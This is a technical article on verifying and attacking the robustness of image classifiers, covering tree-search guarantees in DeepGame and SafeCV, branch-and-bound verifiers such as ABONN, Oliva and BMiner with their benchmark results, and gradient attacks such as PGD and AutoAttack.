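Wu and colleagues use this argument to cover a whole region with balls centred on grid images, where a ball is the set of images within a given distance of its centre. Rounding every value of an image to the nearest grid value changes each by at most half a step. Every image is therefore within half a "grid width" of some grid image. The grid width, written *d*(*k*, τ) for the distance measure L*k* and the step size τ, is the distance between opposite corners of a grid cell. (It is not the distance limit *d*.)

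| Distance | Grid width for *n* values | MNIST, step 0.01 | VGG-16 input, step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | *n*τ | 7.84 | 1,505 |
| L2 | √*n* × τ | 0.28 | 3.88 |
| L-infinity | τ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For an MNIST digit under L2, half the grid width is 14 steps, so each ball must extend far beyond the neighbouring grid images.

A grid image is a misclassification aggregator if any wrong label in its ball implies that the grid image itself has a wrong label. In other words, if the network classifies the centre correctly, it classifies the whole ball correctly. This is certain when half the grid width is no more than the certified distance, which gives the condition

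*d*(*k*, τ) ≤ 2*g* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂)

for every grid image in the region.

If the condition holds, the error is at most half a grid width, *d*(*k*, τ)/2. The nearest adversarial example lies within that distance of some grid image, which must also have a wrong label. The nearest adversarial example on the grid is therefore at most *d*(*k*, τ)/2 further from the original than the true nearest one. With a grid width of 0.4 and a nearest grid example at distance 2.0, the maximum safe radius would be between 1.8 and 2.0.

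In practice, DeepGame uses a step size chosen in advance rather than deriving one from this condition. Wu explains that tight Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate, so the method assumes that a constant exists. The guarantee then holds only if the chosen step is small enough for the network.

The grid also leaves a small gap at the edge of the region. With two pixels, a step of 0.1 and an L2 limit of 0.1, the region contains five grid images: the original and its four neighbours. Raising both pixels by 0.0707 gives an image inside the region, but the nearest grid image of the five is 0.0765 away, more than half the grid width (0.0707). Checking grid images slightly beyond the limit would close this gap.

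### A class boundary breaks the condition

The definitions imply a more serious problem with the condition, which Wu and colleagues do not point out. If the region contains adversarial examples, then somewhere between them and the original image there is a boundary where the top two classes have equal scores. We can choose a point on that boundary, well inside the region, and find the grid image nearest to it.

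1. The distance between the two is at most *d*(*k*, τ)/2.
2. The margin is zero at the boundary, and it can grow by at most *K*₁ + *K*₂ per unit of distance. The grid image's margin is therefore at most (*K*₁ + *K*₂) × *d*(*k*, τ)/2.
3. The condition requires the margin to be at least (*K*₁ + *K*₂) × *d*(*k*, τ)/2.

Both can be true only if the margin equals this value. This requires the boundary point to lie as far from the grid as possible and the margin to fall at the maximum rate all the way there. Under L1 or L2 with at least two pixels, the points furthest from the grid are isolated, while a boundary between two classes is a line or surface, so some boundary point always breaks the condition. Under L-infinity, both can be true only if the boundary runs exactly midway between grid points.

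A smaller step τ doesn't help. The toy network with four pixels keeps its label as long as the third pixel is more than 0.45 brighter than the first. If the difference between its two scores is the third pixel minus the first minus 0.45, and each class has an L1 constant of 0.5, the condition requires a margin of at least 2τ at every grid image.

| Step size | Smallest margin on the grid | Margin required |
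|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The smallest margin shrinks as fast as the requirement, so it is always four times too small.

A second argument reaches the same result without Lipschitz constants. On an MNIST digit under L2, every ball reaches 14 steps along a single pixel, so it contains all the neighbouring grid images. The network classifies the original correctly, so if the original is a misclassification aggregator, the network classifies its neighbours correctly too. If those neighbours are also aggregators, the network classifies their neighbours correctly, and so on to the edge of the region. Assuming that every grid image is an aggregator therefore already implies that the grid contains no adversarial example.

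The theorem can certify that a region is safe, but it is of little use for measuring the radius of an unsafe region, because once tree search has found an adversarial example inside the region, the error bound of half a grid width applies only in the case of exact equality.

### SafeCV's two earlier theorems

Wicker and colleagues had published a similar guarantee for SafeCV, with balls of L1 radius τ/2 around the grid images. These balls are too small to cover the region. With two pixels and a step of 0.1, the centre of a grid cell is at L1 distance 0.1 from all four corners, but the balls have a radius of only 0.05. The balls cover half the area with two pixels, a sixth of the volume with three, and less than one part in 10¹⁹³⁰ with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. DeepGame's grid width corrects this error. L-infinity balls would also cover the region, and Wicker and colleagues allow other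 distance measures as long as the balls do so.

Their second theorem requires the step size to be at most 2ℓ divided by the Lipschitz constant. Here ℓ is the "minimum confidence gap", the smallest difference in the original class's score between any two images with different labels.

For any continuous network with at least two possible labels, the gap in score between images with different labels can be arbitrarily small. As a picture labelled "cat" changes gradually into one with another label, the label switches at some point, and the images just before and just after the switch have almost the same cat score. Bringing these images closer together makes the difference as small as desired, so the theorem allows no positive step size.

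Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images or computing it by reachability analysis, which bounds the outputs a network can produce. An estimate from a data set would be positive only because the data set leaves out the images near the boundary.

### A sound way to use the margins

The proof can use a ball of a different size around each image, with the image's certified distance as the radius. The program computes this distance for every image it tests, and the proof is complete when the balls cover the region. If they leave gaps, the program tests more images there. It stops if it finds an adversarial example.

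The following example uses one pixel, which starts at 0.40. The label changes when the pixel reaches 0.52, and the two Lipschitz constants add up to 2.

| Value tested | Margin | Certified distance | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.515 |
| 0.515 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.519 |

Four runs of the network prove that the pixel can rise by almost 0.119 without changing the label. The true limit is 0.12. The balls shrink near the boundary, so the program needs many tests there and few elsewhere. On the toy network with four pixels, a single ball around the original is enough. The margin is 0.25 and the constants add up to 1, so the ball certifies every distance below 0.25, which is exactly the maximum safe radius.

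In principle, this method can prove any radius below the true one, because the margin then stays above some positive value throughout the region. A fine enough uniform grid would also work there. But the number of images to test grows exponentially with the number of input values. Wu and colleagues show that the time to solve their game is only polynomial in *d*/τ, the number of steps that fit within the limit. A smaller step still greatly increases the computation, because the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of input values. If each of 784 pixels can move one step up or down under L-infinity, the grid has 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, images. Halving the step to allow two moves each way gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

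### Lower bounds from admissible A*

DeepGame computes lower bounds on the maximum safe radius using A* search with its original, admissible estimate of the remaining distance. That estimate is the altered image's certified distance, which is never too high because no image within that distance of the altered image is misclassified.

The search goes through the tree level by level. When it has explored a level completely without finding an adversarial example, the distance of that level becomes the new lower bound. Wu justifies this by stating that all images at the same depth are equally far from the original. With a step of 0.1, two moves can lead to these distances:

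| Two moves | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise two different pixels | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.1 |
| Raise the same pixel twice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Raise a pixel and lower it again | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The statement is true under L1, except for moves that undo earlier ones and steps cut short at 0 or 1, but it is false under L2, which DeepGame's main experiments used. With τ = 0.1, one pixel can have moved by 0.4 after four complete levels, while an adversarial example at the next level that changes five pixels by 0.1 each is at a distance of 0.224. The correct lower bound for grid images after *t* levels is √(*t* + 1) × τ, which grows much more slowly than the depth.

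The search order has a related problem. A* adds the distance so far to an estimate of the remaining distance, but L2 distances along different pixels don't add this way. In the next table, changing pixels 1 and 2 produces the nearest adversarial example, and changing pixels 3, 4 and 5 produces a more distant one. The example assumes that every other image has a higher total.

| Pixels changed by 0.1 | Distance so far | Estimate of the rest | Sum | Root of the sum of squares |
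|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.112 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.143 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (adversarial) | 0.173 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 1 and 2 (adversarial) | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

With the sum, A* follows pixels 3, 4 and 5 and stops at distance 0.173. It never continues from pixel 1 because its total of 0.200 is too high, so it misses the example at 0.141. The estimate is correct, but adding it to the L2 distance can overstate the distance of the final image. The last column corrects this if every move takes a value further from its original. The search then tries pixel 1 before the pair 3 and 4, and finds the nearest example.

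A correct lower bound on the grid doesn't cover the images between grid points. By the error bound, a proof for all images would have to subtract half the grid width (14τ for an MNIST digit under L2) from that lower bound. Completing *t* levels of the search gives a lower bound of √(*t* + 1) × τ, so the difference stays at or below zero until the search has completed 196 levels, whatever the step size. There are about 10²⁴⁹ ways to change 196 of the 784 pixels by one step each.

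### Alpha-beta pruning for feature robustness

When player I plays against player II, DeepGame replaces A* with alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for games such as chess. The program keeps a value called alpha, the best result player I has secured so far, and another called beta, the best that player II has found in the current branch. When beta is no higher than alpha, player I has no reason to choose this branch, so the program skips the rest of it.

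The order in which the program searches the features changes its running time but not its answer. In the cat picture, an adversarial example needs five changed pixels in the grass, four in the trees, and three each in the sky and the cat. If the program starts with the grass, alpha becomes 5. It can then dismiss the sky after finding one adversarial example there with three changed pixels, and it can dismiss the trees and the cat just as quickly. If it starts with the sky, alpha is only 3. It must then search both the trees and the grass thoroughly, since neither contains a three-pixel example.

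A complete search of a single feature is enough for a lower bound on feature robustness, because player I can always choose that feature.

The grid error is smaller when all changes must stay within one feature, because fewer values can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so half the grid width under L2 is about 28 steps, compared with about nine for a feature with a tenth of these values. A proof still needs Lipschitz constants to cover the images between grid points.

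### The bounds DeepGame reported

Wu and colleagues ran the tree search for upper bounds and the two other algorithms for lower bounds. Their 2018 results for two images, both in L2 distance, were:

| Image | Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST "4" | maximum safe radius | 0.012 | 2.84 |
| CIFAR-10 "ship" | feature robustness | 0.48 | 1.75 |

The upper bound for the digit is about 240 times the lower bound, so the two barely narrow down how far away the nearest adversarial example is. The upper bound, 2.84, corresponds to turning eight pixels from black to white, and the lower bound, 0.012, to changing one pixel by three of its 255 brightness steps.

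The lower figure, 0.012, covers only images on the grid if it is the distance of a fully explored level, as the algorithm specifies. The original image's own certified distance could prove this lower bound for all images, but only if the two Lipschitz constants add up to no more than the margin divided by 0.012. That limit is about 83 with the largest possible margin of 1.

The bounds for the ship are closer, with a ratio of 3.6. The exact lower bound is unclear because Wu gives 0.48 as a distance at which at least one feature is robust, but also says the lower bound rises from 0.42 to 0.56 over three iterations.

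For the digit, A* and tree search iterations both took minutes at first, but A* iterations took hours once the tree had grown. In the feature robustness experiments, iterations took seconds to minutes for small features and up to hours for large ones. A small distance limit kept the whole computation to minutes, but it also limits the radius a run can certify.

Wu later extended the approach to videos, where player I chooses a pattern of motion between two frames instead of a group of pixels. That version still uses A* for the lower bounds but replaces Monte-Carlo tree search with a gradient-based search for the upper bounds.

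### The same proof for VGG-16

A VGG-16 input has 150,528 values, so the L2 grid width is about 388 times the step size. If every grid image has a margin of 0.5 and all Lipschitz constants are 1, the condition requires a grid width of at most 0.5. The step can then be at most 0.0013, which is about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

Under these assumptions, one run on the original photograph certifies an L2 distance of 0.25. Certifying twice that distance with balls of this size is practically impossible, because in *n* dimensions a ball with twice the radius has 2*ⁿ* times the volume. If no image in the larger region has a margin above 0.5 and no value in the original photograph is 0 or 1, covering the region takes at least 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10⁴⁵³¹³, balls.

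Constants of 1 are also very optimistic for a large network. A simple way to get a sound constant is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. VGG-16's ReLU, pooling and softmax layers never increase L2 distances, but its 16 layers with trained weights can. If each of those 16 could double a distance, the product would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A margin of 0.5 would then certify a distance of 0.000004, about a thousandth of the distance covered by changing one colour value by one brightness level. The grid condition would require a step of about 0.00000002.

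The product can be far higher than the true constant because the layers may stretch in different directions. If one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, the product is 4, but the true constant is 1 because the layers cancel out. Tighter methods can consider several layers together. They can also compute a constant that holds only within the region, since the proof doesn't need it to hold elsewhere.

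All of these methods need the network's weights. Someone who sees only the outputs can measure how much the scores change between pairs of images, but a steeper change may exist between two images that nobody has tried. If the largest observed rate is 3 for both classes but the true constant is 30, a margin of 0.6 appears to certify a distance of 0.1, when the guaranteed distance is only 0.01. SafeCV can search for adversarial examples without access to the weights, but it cannot guarantee safety without them.

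## Using tree search inside a branch-and-bound verifier

Branch and bound divides a region of images by the behaviour of the network's neurons rather than covering it with safe balls, which would take far too many balls. A verifier may prove one part safe in a single step, even though that part can contain infinitely many images. ABONN uses Monte-Carlo tree search to decide which part to examine next.

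### Splitting on one neuron at a time

A ReLU neuron is called active when it passes on a positive input and inactive when it outputs zero. In either state it is linear, which makes it easy to analyse. Unstable neurons, which are active for some images in the region and inactive for others, are harder. A fast approximate verifier encloses the bent graph of each unstable neuron between straight lines, which makes the computed range of possible outputs too wide.

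The verifier returns a margin bound, which is a lower bound on the correct class's lead over its nearest rival across the region. If the bound is positive, the region is safe. If it is negative, the verifier also returns the input where its simplified model does worst, and the program runs the real network on that input. The input is an adversarial example if the network mislabels it and a false alarm otherwise.

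A network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1 is enough to show what happens next. Suppose the lead of the correct class is 0.2 + ReLU(*x*) − 0.5*x*, and the verifier assumes only that the ReLU's output is at least 0. The margin bound is then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, at *x* = 1. But the real lead at *x* = 1 is 0.7, so this is a false alarm. The program splits the problem in two:

- If the neuron is active, the lead is 0.2 + 0.5*x* with *x* at least 0, so it is never below 0.2.
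- If the neuron is inactive, the lead is 0.2 − 0.5*x* with *x* at most 0, so it is again never below 0.2.

Both margin bounds are positive, which proves the whole region safe.

Verifying a real network takes many splits. Each false alarm leads to a split on one more neuron, and the sub-problems form a binary tree with the original problem at the root. Plain branch and bound keeps the sub-problems in a queue and takes them in order of arrival, so it works through the tree level by level.

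The program has to choose which sub-problem to examine next and which neuron to split on. ABONN changes only the rule for choosing sub-problems and takes its rule for choosing neurons from an earlier method, DeepSplit.

### Why a finished search is a proof

Every image in the region makes a given neuron either active or inactive, so a split never loses an image, and the sub-problems at the ends of the branches together cover the whole region. If a sound verifier proves each sub-problem safe, the region contains no adversarial example. By contrast, a complete search of SafeCV's tree would miss the images between the grid points.

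The search must also end. Once the verifier has split on every neuron, the network is linear within each sub-problem, so the verifier no longer needs to approximate and any adversarial example it reports is real. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to prove that branch and bound is sound and complete. The argument holds for any visiting order that eventually reaches every open sub-problem.

In the worst case, a network with 512 neurons could have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, fully split sub-problems, which is too many to check in practice. But the verifier usually proves a sub-problem safe long before it has fixed every neuron. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the trees that plain branch and bound built had between 50 and 1,000 nodes.

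### When the visiting order matters

If the region contains no adversarial example, the verifier has to prove that every branch is safe, so the order in which it explores them hardly matters. Every order produces the same set of sub-problems, as long as the choice of which neuron to split depends only on the splits above it in the tree.

If an adversarial example exists, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one. Suppose it first finds a real adversarial example at level 10 of the tree and proves no sub-problem safe before then. A level-by-level search examines all 1,023 sub-problems in the levels above, and then part of level 10. A search that picks the right branch every time examines 21 sub-problems: the root and two at each of the ten levels below it.

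An unlucky search order can also delay finding a counterexample. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) extends Marabou, a branch-and-bound verifier, with a method for ruling out sub-problems. On a set of language-processing networks, the extended verifier proved 266 properties, up from 242, but found 575 counterexamples, down from 596. Davis and Wu attribute the drop to chance changes in the search order.

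Gradient attacks can also find adversarial examples, with less computation than branch and bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier, runs one before it starts branch and bound. On the four sets of image problems that Davis and Wu gave it, this attack found every adversarial example that the verifier reported. A clever order for visiting subproblems is therefore useful mainly when adversarial examples exist but a quick attack misses them.

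### How ABONN chooses a sub-problem

Fukuda and colleagues give each sub-problem a score for how likely it is to contain an adversarial example:

- minus infinity, if the verifier has proved it safe;
- plus infinity, if the verifier has found a real adversarial example in it;
- otherwise λ × depth/*K* + (1 − λ) × *p*/*p*_min.

Here *K* is the number of ReLU neurons, *p* is the margin bound, and λ balances the two terms. The paper does not define *p*_min, but it is presumably the most negative margin bound so far, since the score is meant to lie between 0 and 1. A very negative bound raises the score because the sub-problem looks far from safe. Greater depth also raises it, because the verifier approximates less after more splits, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect a real adversarial example.

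Each round starts at the root and goes down to a sub-problem that the program has not yet split. At each fork, ABONN takes the child with the higher value of

score + *c* × √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of nodes in the parent's part of the tree and *n* the number in the child's part. This is the usual UCB rule, with tree sizes in place of visit counts. At the end of the path, the program splits the sub-problem and runs the verifier on both halves. ABONN has no rollouts, because the verifier's result already supplies a score.

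The program then updates the scores back up to the root. Each parent takes the higher score of its two children, where SafeCV and DeepGame would use an average. Taking the maximum also lets the program stop when the root's score becomes infinite. The score reaches plus infinity if the program finds a single real adversarial example, and minus infinity only if every branch ends in a proved sub-problem.

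The depth term matters very little for the networks Fukuda and colleagues tested. With λ at its default of 0.5, depth adds about 0.0015 to the score of a sub-problem 20 levels deep in a network of 6,756 neurons, while the bound adds up to 0.5. Unless λ is close to 1, it mainly sets how much the bound counts relative to the exploration bonus.

### A worked example

Fukuda and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network whose output must stay above −2.5. The verifier's bound for the original problem is −2.7, a false alarm. The first split gives sub-problems with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, which are also false alarms. The scores can be calculated by assuming that the network has four ReLU neurons, that *p*_min is −2.7, and that λ and *c* have their default values of 0.5 and 0.2.

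| | Sub-problem A | Sub-problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | −2.52 | −2.65 |
| Depth term | 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125 |
| Bound term | 0.5 × 2.52/2.7 = 0.467 | 0.5 × 2.65/2.7 = 0.491 |
| Score | 0.592 | 0.616 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.2 × √(2 ln 3 / 1) = 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Total | 0.888 | 0.912 |

ABONN therefore splits B. One of the two new sub-problems has a bound of −2 and contains a real counterexample, so the search ends after five runs of the verifier. Plain branch and bound also splits A and needs seven runs.

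The scores can also lead the search away from a branch if splitting it lowers its score. Suppose that splitting B had instead produced one safe sub-problem and one false alarm with a bound of −0.75. The false alarm would score 0.5 × 2/4 + 0.5 × 0.75/2.7 = 0.389, and B's score would drop to this value. With the bonus, B's total would be 0.596 and A's would be 0.951, so the program would search A next.

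### ABONN's results

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems under L-infinity distance, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. They chose problems of medium difficulty, judged by the size of the tree that plain branch and bound built. The table shows how many problems each program solved, either by proving robustness or by finding an adversarial example.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Problems | Plain branch and bound | Alpha-beta-CROWN | ABONN |
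|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 BASE | 4,852 | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 WIDE | 6,244 | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 DEEP | 6,756 | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

ABONN solved slightly fewer problems than plain branch and bound on MNIST. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, it solved 248 of 336 problems, compared with 76 for plain branch and bound and 110 for alpha-beta-CROWN.

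The comparison with plain branch and bound is more informative because both programs used the same approximate verifiers and the same rule for choosing neurons. Alpha-beta-CROWN was at a disadvantage because it is designed for GPUs, and Fukuda and colleagues ran everything on a machine with eight CPU cores and 16 GB of memory.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the speed-up over plain branch and bound. Its abstract reports up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, but its results section gives about 1 to 5 times on MNIST and 20 to 80 times on CIFAR-10, which would put many CIFAR-10 problems above the stated maximum. The numbers of solved problems are a more reliable basis for comparing the two methods.

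For two of the networks, Fukuda and colleagues also separated the problems with adversarial examples from those that ended in a proof. On the smaller MNIST network, ABONN was faster when an adversarial example existed and about as fast otherwise, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10 DEEP, it was faster in both cases. A different search order alone should not shorten a proof, and they suggest that their search somehow leads DeepSplit to choose better neurons. They left this explanation for future work.

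VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many ReLUs as the largest network in the test.

### Oliva: the same score without Monte-Carlo tree search

When Fukuda and colleagues removed the exploration bonus, ABONN still did well, and in one of three experiments it did slightly better. The search may therefore not need MCTS. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Fukuda's, keep ABONN's score but drop the UCB rule in Oliva, which has two versions.

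The greedy version always goes to the child with the higher score. The annealed version makes more random choices early on. Its "temperature", *T*, starts at 1 and falls by 1% every round. At each fork, the search calculates exp(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is the difference between the two children's scores. With that probability it picks a child by a fair coin toss, and otherwise it takes the one with the higher score.

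The scores of sub-problems A and B in the worked example differ by 0.024. In the first round, the program would pick A, the lower-scoring child, about 49% of the time. This would fall to 31% after 300 rounds and to about 1% after 500. Each round adds two nodes to the tree, so when scores are this close, the choices stay fairly random until the tree has well over 600 nodes. A child that the verifier has proved safe has a score of minus infinity, so the program never picks it while its sibling is open.

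Zhang and colleagues ran both versions on 690 problems, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds and no graphics processor. The greedy version solved 539 and the annealed version 510. Plain branch and bound solved 276, alpha-beta-CROWN 307, and another verifier, NeuralSAT, 343. But on the larger MNIST network, the annealed version solved 53 problems, fewer than the 65 solved by plain branch and bound.

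Their abstract advertises speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. The full figures for the greedy version show how unusual those cases are:

| Network | Median speed-up | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 1.04 | 2.49 | 22.02 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1.10 | 1.38 | 5.84 |
| CIFAR-10 BASE | 6.93 | 13.73 | 80.97 |
| CIFAR-10 WIDE | 2.95 | 7.48 | 68.44 |
| CIFAR-10 DEEP | 2.80 | 5.37 | 54.23 |
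| All problems | 2.21 | 7.27 | 80.97 |

On one MNIST problem, Oliva's greedy version was 50 times slower than plain branch and bound. As expected, the gains came from problems with adversarial examples, and on the others Oliva performed about as well as plain branch and bound.

Much of the gain may come from exploring deep sub-problems first. Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 for the greedy version on 25 CIFAR-10 problems. At λ = 1 the score leaves out the margin bound and favours the deepest open sub-problem, so the search is effectively depth-first. The average speed-up over plain branch and bound stayed between 3.39 and 4.69 across all settings. A depth-first program would have been a tougher baseline, but neither the ABONN paper nor the Oliva paper includes one in its main comparison.

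### Is MCTS the problem?

Zhang and colleagues criticise ABONN for following a fixed policy. If its scores point to the wrong branches, running it again repeats the same search. The annealed version of Oliva makes different random choices each time, so another run may succeed where the first failed.

A direct comparison of ABONN and Oliva used 34 problems with adversarial examples. On those that took more than 300 seconds, the annealed version of Oliva was often faster than ABONN, and it solved several that ABONN did not. On one problem, ABONN found nothing even when allowed to run past the time limit, while repeated runs of Oliva found an adversarial example.

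The comparison favours Oliva, because several runs with different seeds use more computing time than one, up to 5,000 seconds for five full runs. The criticism applies more to ABONN's selection rule than to MCTS in general, because DeepGame's tree search draws its moves at random and ABONN could do the same. Zhang and colleagues did not run ABONN on the full set of 690 problems, so it is unclear which program is better overall.

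### A retest in 2026

In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Oliva and alpha-beta-CROWN on 500 problems, 100 for each of five networks with the same designs as before. This time they counted proofs and adversarial examples separately.

| Network | Oliva: proofs | Oliva: adversarial examples | Alpha-beta-CROWN: proofs | Alpha-beta-CROWN: adversarial examples |
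|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 72 | 7 | 89 | 4 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 39 | 10 | 51 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 BASE | 69 | 10 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 WIDE | 51 | 9 | 70 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 DEEP | 53 | 8 | 71 | 0 |
| Total | 284 | 44 | 364 | 7 |

Oliva found six times as many adversarial examples as alpha-beta-CROWN but solved fewer problems overall, 328 against 371. In the 2025 test, Oliva had been far ahead. Three of the four authors had also worked on Oliva, so inexperience with it can't explain the reversal.

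The choice of problems may explain it. For the 2025 test, Zhang and colleagues first tried an L-infinity limit of 8/255 for each image and changed it only if plain branch and bound solved the problem without splitting. That limit is fairly large, so many of their problems may have contained adversarial examples, which suits Oliva. In the 2026 test, most of the solved problems ended in a proof. ABONN's 2025 lead over alpha-beta-CROWN may also depend on the choice of problems, but Ren and colleagues did not include ABONN.

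### Skipping steps on the way to a proof

When most problems end in a proof, a verifier gains more from reducing the computation on each branch than from reordering the branches. BMiner, a program by Ren and colleagues, does this. Plain branch and bound runs the verifier after every split along a branch, although only the last run, where the margin bound turns positive, contributes to the proof. BMiner makes several splits at once to try to skip the earlier runs.

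For example, suppose the margin bound is −2.0 at the root and −1.5 after five splits. At that rate of 0.1 per split, the bound would reach zero after 20 splits, so BMiner next runs the verifier at the 20th split and corrects its estimate according to the result. If it overshoots, it searches backwards for the first split at which the bound is positive.

The method relies on the bound rising steadily as the program splits, which alpha-beta-CROWN's verifier does not guarantee. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of the branches on four of the networks, but along only 72% on the larger MNIST network. A temporary fall doesn't make the proof unsound, but it can slow verification.

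BMiner was 17% to 29% faster than alpha-beta-CROWN on average, depending on the network, and 45% faster in the best case. It solved 385 of the 500 problems. It saved the most time on long branches and could be slower than alpha-beta-CROWN when almost all branches were short.

### Looking ahead before each split

The choice of neuron affects proofs as well as the search for adversarial examples, because a good split leaves fewer sub-problems to prove. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try out several splits before committing to one:

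1. Pick 10 to 15 promising neurons with a quick rule.
2. For each one, simulate both states, active and inactive.
3. In each case, simulate one more split and recompute the ranges of the other neurons.
4. Score the results, undo the simulation, and split on the neuron with the best score.

One score counts how many other neurons a split makes stable. If the split stabilizes *a* neurons on one side and *b* on the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilizes nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores 0.8, while one that stabilizes five on each side scores 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because the program has to prove both sides.

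This resembles game-playing programs that look a few moves ahead, but it isn't MCTS, because the verifier examines every outcome for a short list of candidates and keeps no statistics from earlier simulations. FSB, the standard rule in alpha-beta-CROWN, is the special case that looks one split ahead at every decision. Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most sub-problems.

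Lookahead helped most in Marabou, on problems defined by patterns of neuron activity, where it raised the number solved from 30 to 47 out of 235. Other settings solved between 36 and 47. On MNIST networks, the change ranged from 3 fewer problems solved to 11 more, out of 500.

In tests of alpha-beta-CROWN on a powerful graphics processor, lookahead solved only two more image problems across six networks, but it shortened the proofs that needed branch and bound by 15% to 24% on average. Lookahead helps only on hard problems. In Marabou, it increased the solving time for one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds but cut the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

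Davis and Wu use similar simulations to collect facts rather than choose splits. Their program sets each unstable neuron to active and then to inactive, and records what follows. For instance, it may find that neuron 8 must be inactive whenever neuron 3 is active. Any sub-problem with both neurons active is then impossible, so the program can discard it without running the verifier. This raised the number of MNIST properties that Marabou proved from 102 to 137, a 34% increase. Alpha-beta-CROWN gained one to four proofs on each of four sets of 200 problems.

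Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use the rules for choosing splits to find the neurons that the verifier approximates worst. Their program then calculates tighter bounds for these neurons by considering several neurons together, instead of splitting on them. With these bounds, Marabou solved 49% more MNIST robustness problems. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) handles properties that compare two runs of a network by splitting on the difference between corresponding neurons in the two runs.

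### Reusing an earlier search

Developers often need to verify a network again after changing it slightly. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, which starts from the tree of sub-problems built for the old network. Olive uses that tree to estimate which sub-problems are most likely to contain an adversarial example for the new network, and examines those first. One version is greedy, and the other also explores less likely sub-problems in case the old tree is misleading.

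In tests on 1,445 problems from 15 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Olive was clearly faster than Ivan, an earlier incremental verifier, on problems with adversarial examples, and about as fast on problems that ended in a proof. Oliva showed the same pattern.

Results from one search can also speed up later checks of the same network. To narrow down the maximum safe radius of an image, a program may check whether the image is safe at distance 0.04, then at 0.02, then at 0.03. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier has ruled out. A combination that leads to no adversarial example within distance 0.04 leads to none within 0.02 either, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. The reverse doesn't hold, so the check at 0.03 can reuse results from 0.04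 but not from 0.02. In the Marabou verifier, this reuse made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

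## Choosing a method for a large classifier and checking its result

Suppose a tester wants to check the claim that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value alters the label a classifier the size of VGG-16 gives to a photograph. In an ordinary image file, this limit lets each of the 150,528 values move up or down by at most two brightness levels. The limit is an L-infinity distance, so an attacker may change every value at once. Even if values stay on whole brightness levels, the region contains more than 10¹⁰⁵²⁰⁰ images.

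### Trying to break the claim

Tree search needs only the network's outputs, but its published results on VGG-16 are not evidence for or against this claim. Each SafeCV move sets a pixel's values to 0 or 1, so a single move almost always takes the image outside the region. DeepGame takes smaller steps that can stay inside the region, but each step changes only one value, and DeepGame chooses the direction at random during rollouts.

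Changing input values in random directions wastes most of the allowed change. If moving any value by one unit shifts the gap between the top two logits by 0.001, and these effects add up, then moving every value by 2/255 in the direction that narrows the gap reduces it by 1.18. Random directions typically change the gap by 0.003, about 390 times less, because most of the effects cancel. A single gradient computation gives the direction that narrows the gap for every value.

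AutoAttack, a widely used test of robustness, runs four attacks in turn on each image and stops once one succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction of the gradient and moves any value past the limit back to it. The third uses gradients to look for the nearest class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs. With the standard settings, an image on which all four fail takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries, or roughly a minute on a computer that classifies 200 images per second. A VGG-16 trained without any defence usually fails at 2/255 within seconds.

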